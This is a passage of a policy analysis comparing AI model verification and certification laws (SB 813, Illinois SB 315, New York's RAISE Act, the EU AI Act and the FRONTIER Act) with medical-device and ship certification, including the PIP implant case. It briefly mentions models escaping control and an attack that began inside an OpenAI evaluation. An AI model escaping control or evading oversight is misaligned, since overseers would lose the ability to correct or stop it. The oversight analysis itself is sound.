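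The Business Software Alliance raised two further problems. It is unclear who "identifies" a standard, or by what procedure, now that the state no longer has to develop any. And if courts take audits into account, companies may feel they have to buy voluntary audits as a defence. The group wanted the law to say that the absence of an audit cannot by itself establish negligence. SB 813 says only that failure to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability, so a claimant may still ask a jury to consider why Alder never had its model audited. People who want more audits might welcome this pressure, which costs the state nothing and leaves the developer free to refuse an audit.

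### Should certification protect a developer from lawsuits?

The argument for protection is that developers needed a reason to join SB 813's scheme, which was always voluntary. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, described the plan as combining "legal risk mitigation, regulatory innovation, and business incentive alignment". A developer would submit to outside experts, who could update their standards faster than a legislature, and would get more legal certainty in return. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill, arguing that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to regulate and that wide adoption depends on trust and legal clarity. *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, welcomed a predictable framework without heavy-handed regulation but warned against deciding too early what the rules should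 be and who certifies good faith.

The certifiers were also supposed to verify "heightened care", which is more than the ordinary care that negligence law requires. If they did this reliably, a certified developer would rarely be negligent, and the shield would deprive few victims of a winning claim. The case for the shield depends heavily on certifiers being that reliable and on developers staying as careful after certification.

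The Judiciary Committee's staff doubted both. They expected certified developers to do little more than the certificate required, since further precautions would cost money and bring no legal benefit. A company that used a certified product would have an even worse incentive, to avoid looking for dangers, because it could be liable only for intentional misconduct. The staff gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified software for self-driving cars and sends the cars out anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither that company nor the developer. The penalty for a bad certificate would be that the certifier might lose its designation, which would not compensate the family.

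A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute pointed out that the defence depended on whether the product held a certificate at the moment of injury. The defence would therefore have protected a developer even if the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate and the Attorney General had begun to remove the certifier. The coalition also objected to giving private bodies public authority on vague terms, under which the Attorney General had to designate at least one certifier even if no applicant was good enough.

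The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people bringing such lawsuits, argued that immunity would make a difference only where it did harm. Courts already let a company argue that it met its duty of care by following good safety standards, so a certifier's clients can win without immunity if its standards are good. If the standards are poor, immunity defeats claims that ought to succeed. This argument is persuasive about the outcome of a trial, but it overlooks that a careful developer with a sound certificate could still spend years in court before winning. Supporters of immunity wanted to spare it that. A presumption that a claimant can rebut would be a compromise, since it gives courts a reason to end weak cases early while letting strong ones proceed.

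Business groups also opposed the bill, although their members stood to gain from the shield. The Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" had no objective meaning and that the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise to choose certifiers. TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred to build on international standards bodies and thought industry would have too little say. In January 2026, after the voluntary scheme had lost its protection in court, TechNet added that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

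Both sides argued from predictions and hypothetical cases, since no AI developer had yet operated under such a shield. The record gives a reason for only the first change to the text, which McNerney accepted in response to objections in the Judiciary Committee's analysis. The January 2026 floor analysis gives no reason for removing the presumption, and the Assembly committee attributes the July clause to "stakeholder feedback" without naming anyone. Still, the enacted rule is very close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do.

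### Illinois requires an audit but attaches no verdict on release

By contrast, Illinois's SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to retain an outside auditor every year from 2028. It applies to developers that build large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 summarises the Illinois bill as it went to the governor. A developer must write, publish, follow and annually update a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. The auditor is entitled to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, and its report has to contain:

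- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with the act;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement where they apply;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has put senior staff in charge of them and given them enough authority;
- the audit's methods, the kind of information the auditor reviewed, the people who took part and any conflicts of interest they have;
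- the lead auditor's signature.

The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can obtain the report, and the developer has to publish a high-level summary of the findings.

None of these provisions makes an adverse report stop a release. Suppose the auditor finds that Alder skipped a round of biological testing that its framework promised. Alder must disclose the main findings in its summary, and the Attorney General can read the details and consider what to do. Meanwhile, Alder may keep selling the model and release the next one. The finding is still worth more than a complaint from outside, because it comes from someone with access to Alder's records and reaches an official who can enforce the law.

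A favourable report covers only compliance with the act, and much of the act requires the developer to follow a framework it wrote itself, which may be lax. The auditor's recommendations might criticise the framework, but SB 315 doesn't make the auditor's view of a safe level binding on Alder. Because the audit is annual, a model may also reach the public months before an auditor examines how the company prepared it. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would displace state audit rules such as these.

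### New York relies on disclosure

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires no outside audit. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

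The framework has to cover the developer's use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the developer decides how large a part they play. If Alder hires a laboratory and its model fails the test, the failure itself has no consequence under the Act. Alder could still be in breach if its own framework promised to hold back a model with that result, or if it made false statements about what the laboratory found. The result would then be evidence of the breach. Critics therefore complain that the Act rewards undemanding frameworks.

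### The EU's presumption, and its exceptions

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has one set of rules for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring or policing, which it calls high-risk, and another for general-purpose models. Under Article 40, if a high-risk system meets a harmonised standard, the authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body has written at the Commission's request and the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal.

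Developers get the presumption by meeting the standard, not by obtaining an outside certificate. Under Article 43, most developers of high-risk systems assess their own products. They need a notified body, an outside certifier designated by a member state, mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as certain medical devices, whose own legislation already requires one. In early drafts of SB 813, by contrast, the certifier wrote the standard, applied it and so conferred the legal benefit.

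Under Article 82, if a national authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must require the company to remove the risk within a period that the authority may set. The presumption therefore determines who has to prove non-compliance, but doesn't guarantee that the product can stay on the market unchanged. Legislators evidently expected standards to miss some dangers. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

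Frontier models fall under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm across the EU. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to reduce the risks. The developer does not need anyone's approval before releasing the model.

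The Commission can, however, arrange an outside evaluation itself. Article 92 allows its AI Office to evaluate a model to establish compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work and demand access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures to reduce it. Article 93 also lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses such a request, or denies access for the evaluation, risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since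 2 August 2026.

A failed expert evaluation can lead to a frontier model's withdrawal from the EU market, but only if the Commission requests the withdrawal. The Commission chooses whether to order an evaluation, who carries it out and how to respond to the result. It can re-examine a model even after a favourable result.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, brings in outside evaluators earlier. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, and Meta has refused. Until a harmonised standard exists, Article 55 lets a developer rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties. This gives less protection than the presumption under Article 40, but a developer that stays outside the Code has to show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

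The Code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models alongside their own staff. A developer can do without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or if the developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

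The signatory itself judges whether the systemic risks are acceptable, and it commits to go ahead only if it finds that they are. The evaluators' results are part of the evidence. If Alder had signed the Code and its outside laboratory reported 9 helpful answers where Alder's own limit was 2, Alder could not honestly treat the model as within the limit. But it might still release the model, arguing that the laboratory's requests were unrealistic or that other safeguards made the risk acceptable. It would have to give the AI Office a report on the model, normally with the laboratory's report attached or linked. The AI Office could then disagree with Alder and order its own evaluation, but the model might already be on sale by then.

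## How would the FRONTIER Act use a verifier's finding?

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. Under their proposal, a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and requires AI companies to buy regulation from private firms it licenses. These firms compete to find better ways of reaching the outcome, and a firm whose clients fall short can lose its licence.

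California's independent verification organizations (IVOs) draw on this idea, as do those in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Under the bill, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license and oversee IVOs. These IVOs would assess AI companies and recommend changes, whereas Hadfield and Clark's private firms would regulate the companies. The Secretary of Commerce would have the power to suspend a model.

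### Two outside checks

The bill sorts developers by their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

Every large developer must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether the developer followed it. The auditor must have relevant expertise but needs no licence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The required contents of the auditor's report closely match those in the Illinois law.

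Very large developers need this audit too, and must also retain a licensed IVO. At least every six months, the IVO reports on whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including the risk from models that only employees use. Under the June discussion draft, IVOs would have handled both the audit and these reports, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

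Suppose Alder is a very large developer whose framework allows the model's 9 helpful answers on the biological weapons test. The auditor would report that Alder complied with its framework, while the IVO could report that 9 is too many. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could rule out the most lax ones.

The narrower check has the stronger legal backing. The bill requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and a breach can cost up to $1 million a day. The US Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction. If the auditor found that Alder had released a model that its framework required it to hold back, that finding would be evidence of a violation, and a court could order Alder to comply with the framework. The bill contains no equivalent duty to keep risk at a level the IVO considers acceptable.

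### When is risk mitigation "acceptable"?

The IVO finds mitigation acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

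One way to apply the test is to compare expected values:

acceptable if B > p × L,

where B is the benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and L the loss it would cause. If Alder's model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the mitigation is acceptable as long as the yearly probability of catastrophe is below 2%.

The IVO cannot tell from the laboratory's result of 9 helpful answers whether the model is above or below 2%. That also depends on how many people would try to build a weapon, how many could do the rest of the work, and whether anyone would catch them. The IVO must also estimate the benefits, which is a job for an economist more than a laboratory. If it doubles its estimate of the benefits, the tolerable probability doubles to 4%, so two competent IVOs could run the same tests on the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

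The test is also based on total benefits and total risk, so a developer can pass without taking cheap precautions. Suppose a model passes with a 1% yearly probability of catastrophe, and a $10 million filter would halve that probability. The filter would reduce the expected loss by $5 billion, but the developer doesn't need it to pass. An IVO could still recommend the filter, though the bill only calls for it to recommend changes "necessary to achieve" an acceptable level.

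Licensing would therefore determine much of what "acceptable" means in practice. Each applicant must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use, and the Under Secretary may license it only after finding every element of its plan adequate. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments. Fathom praises the bill for setting one public standard without fixing a testing method in the statute, so that verifiers can improve their methods as the science advances. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a different priority from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. Speaking about AI audits in general, he said that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures and against which standard. He is unlikely to be satisfied with a standard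 that balances all benefits against all catastrophic risks.

### Thirty days after an adverse report

Suppose the IVO concludes that Alder's safeguards are inadequate but sees no imminent danger. The latest dates for the next steps, counted from the day Alder receives the report, are these:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report, with recommended corrective actions, to Alder and the Under Secretary at the same time. |
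| 14 | Alder tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. |
| 21 | The IVO gives Alder a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. |
| 30 | Alder sends the Under Secretary a follow-up report that includes the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the IVO's report. |

The IVO reports to Alder and the government at the same time, so Alder cannot negotiate over a draft that the government never sees. But the IVO sends its later opinion of Alder's plan only to Alder, which has to pass it on by day 30. If the plan is poor, the Under Secretary may have to wait more than a week to learn the IVO's view of it.

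The bill doesn't stop Alder from releasing the model during these 30 days. It also doesn't require a favourable assessment before a release, so a new model could reach the public between two half-yearly reports. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. If the IVO learns something that undermines an earlier favourable finding, it must report this within seven days, and shorter deadlines begin.

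### How the Secretary can stop a model

If the IVO determines that inadequate mitigation poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours and ask the Secretary to consider an emergency order. The Secretary can decline, and can also issue an order without a referral.

The Secretary would normally start with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The order requires only a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger leaves no time. It then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

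A final order requires a written finding with reasons and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on current facts. The Secretary must issue the final order while the provisional one is still in force, and may not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If Alder requests its hearing on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, only five days remain before the provisional order lapses.

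Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds. They can then set aside the final order if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, which is a fairly deferential test. The order stays in force during a lawsuit unless the court suspends it. A developer that violates an order faces penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators face up to 10 years in prison.

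These powers are strong, but they apply only when a catastrophic risk is "present or impending". *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post on the bill, objects that the government would see a great deal but could "still only act on large events". Fathom supports the bill but shares this reservation, and wants the government to have more tools for making companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

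Even so, the Secretary's power goes well beyond the advisory role that OpenAI proposed for the government in early summer.

### Must the developer fix the problem?

If Alder replies honestly and on time that it disagrees with the adverse report and will change nothing, it seems to have done what section 5 of the bill requires. Very large developers face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation if they fail to retain an IVO, give it access, answer its reports, obtain an extra assessment or publish the results, or if they make material misstatements in the follow-up report. The penalties do not cover failure to carry out the IVO's recommendations.

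Section 3(c)(4) complicates this reading by requiring the Under Secretary's rules for IVOs to include "provisions regarding circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". If the developer is the one who must take corrective action, the Under Secretary could make some IVO recommendations compulsory. An adverse finding would then bind the developer in the circumstances the rules describe.

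Some of the bill's wording supports this. Elsewhere, "corrective action" generally means changes that developers make. IVO applicants must explain how they will go about "prescribing" such changes, and section 5 refers to developers' "corrective action obligations". Also, the Under Secretary may license an IVO only if its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of mitigation. An IVO can hardly ensure that by recommendation alone.

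The clause's position suggests instead that it describes when a failing verifier must correct its own work or lose its licence. It appears in a list of rules about licensing and overseeing IVOs, and only IVOs hold licences. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Representative Lori Trahan describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow" and doesn't mention any power to compel developers to make changes. The bill also addresses cases where a developer fails to carry out corrective actions, but the only consequence it attaches is that the IVO may be able to keep its licence.

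The second reading is more likely, because Congress would be unlikely to grant a power to override developers' decisions in half a sentence about licensing. Even on the first reading, that power would be hard to enforce, because the listed penalties do not cover breaches of rules made under section 3(c)(4). The Attorney General might still seek an injunction by arguing that such a rule defines a developer's obligations under section 5. If Congress wants recommendations to be binding, it could say so in one sentence and add a penalty for breaching that duty.

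Under the introduced text, an adverse finding therefore has somewhat more force than it would if Alder only had to consider it. Alder must answer in writing, the IVO judges the answer, and the government and the public see the original findings. People later harmed could cite the published report in court. But Alder makes the decision, unless the risk is imminent and the Secretary intervenes.

### Does a favourable finding protect anyone?

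The provisions on emergency orders do not mention favourable assessments. If the IVO approved Alder's safeguards in March, the Secretary could still suspend the model in April. The bill gives the final decision to the Secretary, who must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the agreement of either the Under Secretary or the IVO.

A recent favourable report would still help Alder at a hearing, where the Secretary has to produce adequate evidence for the order. It would also help in court, since a judge might consider it arbitrary for the Secretary to ignore a detailed assessment without explanation. The Secretary could answer that the IVO weighed the benefits differently, or that new information had emerged since the report.

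The bill does limit the government in another way, whether a developer passed or failed its IVO assessment. Federal officials, including the President, may use only the bill's emergency procedure to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can sue to block any official who tries another route.

The FRONTIER Act protects the verifier, but a favourable finding does not shield the developer from lawsuits. Under the early draft of SB 813, it would have.

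### What the verifier stands to lose

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding that models it verified fail to reach an acceptable level of mitigation, even if nobody has been harmed. The IVO can keep its licence if it shows that it identified the problem and recommended adequate corrective actions, and that the models fell short because the developer did not carry them out. Other grounds for revocation include loss of independence from the AI industry, obsolete methods and a misleading plan.

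This rule carries over the accountability for outcomes in Hadfield and Clark's proposal, and it gives IVOs a reason to be strict. An IVO may lose its business if it approves a bad model, and listing every weakness it can find will give it a defence later. It might therefore recommend so many precautions that neither the developer nor the Under Secretary could tell which were important. However, IVOs also have a reason to be lenient, because the developer chooses which IVO to retain and may prefer a lenient one.

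Victims, however, could recover almost nothing from an IVO. A licensed IVO would be immune from suit under federal and state law if a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed came to pass. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, a term the bill borrows from the federal law that shields makers of pandemic vaccines. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally require. An IVO that met its obligations and followed the Under Secretary's rules would not, as a matter of law, have committed wilful misconduct. Nobody could recover from an IVO for property damage, however careless the IVO was.

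The practical case for immunity is that few firms would apply for a licence without it. A verifier might earn a few million dollars from assessing a model that could contribute to billions in damage, and no insurer is likely to cover the difference. But immunity this broad removes the threat of negligence suits, leaving licence revocation as the main penalty for careless work. The bill also forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations, but its civil penalties apply to developers.

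Revocation may be hard to use if there are few IVOs. If only two held licences and one had verified half the industry, revoking its licence would leave several developers looking for a replacement at once, and an Under Secretary might hesitate to do it. The bill's drafters evidently foresaw some shortage. Developers do not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take a client, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, must report each year on the verifiers' number, capacity and independence.

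The bill does not require a certificate before release, so a developer that couldn't find an IVO could still release its model, although it might face penalties for not having an IVO. A shortage of IVOs would be a much worse bottleneck if release depended on a favourable finding, so any amendment that added this condition would need to deal with the shortage first.

### Stopping a model without a verifier

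On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which takes a different approach. It would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other officials. Penalties for defying an emergency order would reach $20 million a day.

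This approach doesn't depend on a supply of competent verifiers or on anyone's estimate of a model's benefits. Its weakness is that the reporting duty begins with an incident, and the bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. The attack on Hugging Face might not have counted, because it began inside an OpenAI evaluation with a model OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, covers models that a developer uses internally, and its definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a model, with no general exemption for tests.

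### Could a state go further?

The bill as introduced would prevent states from giving outside findings more force. It bars them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting about catastrophic risks. It also expressly bars them from requiring certification or accreditation as a condition of releasing a model. If California passed a law blocking the release of models that failed an assessment, federal law would probably override it, even though the federal scheme contains no such rule.

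*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), a statement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects to this part of the bill. It also criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations, which matters for assessments because employees may know about problems that a verifier has missed.

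Trahan has since moved towards the critics. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version that would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal one, so a state could add a binding rule of its own, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. By 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not published the full text.

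LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracking page, shows that the July bill was referred to two House committees but lists no vote. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and Democrats will then control both chambers. At the panel on 1 December that Keith covered, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, did not expect one either.

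## Where does an outside certificate itself open the market?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model without a favourable finding, and the Secretary could suspend the model despite one. Private certifiers have much more power over medical devices in the EU, merchant ships and American hospitals. Their certificates meet most of the legal requirements for a device to be sold, a ship to sail or a hospital to receive government payments.

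| | EU medical devices | Ships | US hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The manufacturer tests the device. A notified body reviews the results and audits the factory. | A classification society surveys the ship. | A private accreditor inspects the hospital. |
| Who decides? | The notified body | The society, usually on behalf of the country whose flag the ship flies | The accreditor, whose pass the government treats as proof of compliance |
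| Can an authority override a pass? | Yes, if it finds the device dangerous or in breach of the rules | Yes. The flag state stays responsible, and a port can detain the ship. | Yes, after an inspection of its own |
| Can the applicant challenge a refusal? | It can use the body's appeal procedure or try another body. | It can appeal to the society, turn to the flag state or try another society. | It can appeal to the accreditor or ask for a government inspection instead. |
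| Who pays when the certificate is wrong? | The manufacturer, and the notified body if national law makes it liable | The owner, and sometimes the society | Normally the hospital |

### Medical devices in the EU

No regulator authorises a medical device before it goes on sale in the EU, as the European Commission (2012) explained when it proposed the current law. The manufacturer of a medium- or high-risk device, such as a pacemaker, chooses and pays an outside certifier called a notified body. For the riskiest devices, this body usually examines the design and audits the factory procedures meant to ensure that every unit matches it. If the body is satisfied, it issues a certificate that allows the manufacturer to apply the CE marking and sell the device throughout the EU.

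The current rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). Under Article 56, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, a certificate lasts at most five years, and the manufacturer must pass a reassessment to renew it. If the manufacturer stops meeting the requirements and doesn't correct the problem, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate. A failed assessment therefore binds the manufacturer without any official having to act.

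For some of the riskiest implants, a panel of independent experts may also give an opinion on the clinical evidence. The notified body may depart from that opinion but must justify doing so, and the Commission publishes both the opinion and the justification. This is the "follow or publish reasons" step on the scale of legal effect, applied to a private certifier.

A device that passes certification can be sold without official permission, but authorities can still act against it later. A national authority that suspects a problem with a certified device can evaluate it. If the authority finds an unacceptable risk, it must require the manufacturer to correct the problem. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the authority can restrict or recall the device, though it may already be implanted in patients by then.

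If a manufacturer and a notified body disagree about a device's risk class, the national authority decides, but no public authority settles disputes over a refused certificate. The manufacturer can appeal through the body's own procedure or apply to another notified body, which it has to tell about the refusal.

### How PIP kept its certificate

TÜV Rheinland, a German certification group, was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. It approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. The EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class in 2003, so TÜV also had to examine their design. TÜV certified the design of PIP's silicone implants in March 2004 and again in May 2009.

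The approved design used a gel from an American supplier, NuSil. From October 2002 PIP used a different, unapproved gel, according to the criminal investigation summarised by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). The gel was a cheap industrial silicone. Inspectors from the French health products agency found the substitution during a two-day visit in March 2010. The company was in liquidation within two weeks, and its managers were later convicted of aggravated deception and fraud. French health officials advised women to have the implants removed because they could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation. DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* reports that about 300,000 women in 65 countries were affected.

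TÜV visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit in advance. In that period it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel whenever they heard an audit was coming.

PIP also deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its purchasing database, but it left the NuSil entries, which revealed the fraud. Purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought none, although it made about 20,000 of the implants that year. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department during their visits. They could have discovered the problem by comparing NuSil purchases with the number of implants made, or by asking NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

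TÜV's certificate covered a design that PIP was no longer following. TÜV would not have learned what was in the implants from the design documents, however carefully it had read them.

### Who was responsible for the wrong certificate?

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had PIP implants fitted in Germany in 2008 and removed in 2012, sued TÜV for €40,000. PIP was insolvent by then. Schmitt argued that TÜV would have noticed the wrong silicone if it had read the delivery notes and invoices. A German appeal court rejected her claim because it considered the purpose of certification to be getting products onto the market, not protecting patients. It also thought announced visits were enough when nobody suspected anything.

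Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But a body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate could stand. The Court reasoned that a certifier free to ignore such evidence could not do its job, and so rejected some parties' argument that every such check was optional.

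The Court also held, contrary to the German appeal court, that the notified body's role in certification is to protect the device's end users. National law determines whether those users can claim compensation from it. The EU directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but the Court did not think this was enough to create a right to compensation. Schmitt lost in the German courts later that year.

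Under the ruling, a certifier must investigate only when it has evidence of a problem, so one that looks at very little will seldom have to investigate. The French courts partly dealt with this weakness by asking what TÜV's auditors should have noticed in the records they claimed to have checked.

The French litigation took much longer. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, and the company paid €5.8 million in provisional compensation to 1,700 women, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault. The Cour de cassation quashed that decision in 2018 and sent the case to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) to be heard again.

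In a separate action, the Toulon court ordered TÜV in January 2017 to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 plaintiffs. TÜV appealed, and in February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold it liable. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that the judgment covered more than 13,000 women.

TÜV appealed the 2021 judgment to the Cour de cassation. It argued that comparing gel purchases with production was complicated and made sense only if there was already a reason for suspicion. It also cited a report by French health authorities that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' until late 2009. In May 2023 the court upheld the finding of fault. It agreed that a year of production without any purchase of the approved gel was an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the substitution.

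But the court quashed the award of damages. The Aix judges had held TÜV responsible for implants certified from April 2001, although the fraud started in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory and sent the question of damages to an appeal court in Lyon. A certifier in TÜV's position can therefore be at fault without having to pay for all the harm the manufacturer caused.

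In January 2026 the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women final compensation of between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. Their lawyer expected more such decisions over the next two years. The women had waited almost 16 years since the inspection at PIP, the company that made the breast implants. PIP was bankrupt, so without a claim against the certifier they would have had little chance of compensation.

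### What happens when there are too few certifiers?

Regulation 2017/745 made certification stricter after PIP. Notified bodies must normally audit manufacturers every year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Every notified body also had to qualify again under the new rules. Europe had about 80 notified bodies in 2012, but only 36 had qualified by January 2023, according to a Commission proposal of that month. By October 2022, these bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates.

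Devices already on sale needed new certificates too, and the old ones were due to run out by May 2024. In March 2023 the EU therefore gave manufacturers more time, until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, if they applied for a new certificate by a set date. The extension kept useful devices available to patients, and it also let certificates issued under the 1993 directive, under which TÜV had certified PIP, remain valid years longer than planned.

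Mondaq's *The EU Medical Device Shake‑Up* (2026), an article for device companies, blames the delay on unclear guidance and the lack of an exemption for existing devices, as well as limited notified-body capacity. It describes backlogs, slower innovation and a greater risk of supply disruption, and says some companies have reconsidered selling in the EU at all.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed lighter certification for medical devices. Certificates would no longer expire after five years as a rule, and notified bodies would instead review them periodically, as Borrás explains in *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. Notified bodies would carry out surveillance audits only every two years and could routinely do them remotely, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026).

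The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the medical device reform on 3 December 2026. It wants to let manufacturers make certain updates to a device without repeating the whole assessment, and to halve the fees small companies pay to have devices for children or rare diseases assessed, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. Parliament and the EU's member states must still agree on the reform.

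PIP's history gives mixed evidence about remote audits. An auditor on a video call would have had little chance of finding hidden containers of gel, but could have read the purchasing records that exposed the fraud.

### Ships and the societies that certify them

A merchant ship needs two kinds of certificate. A class certificate confirms that the ship meets the technical rules of a classification society, a private body that the shipowner chooses and pays. A statutory certificate confirms that the ship meets international safety and pollution conventions, and is the responsibility of the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. A ship must have its class certificate before it can get a statutory one. Many flag states let the classification society issue the statutory certificate too.

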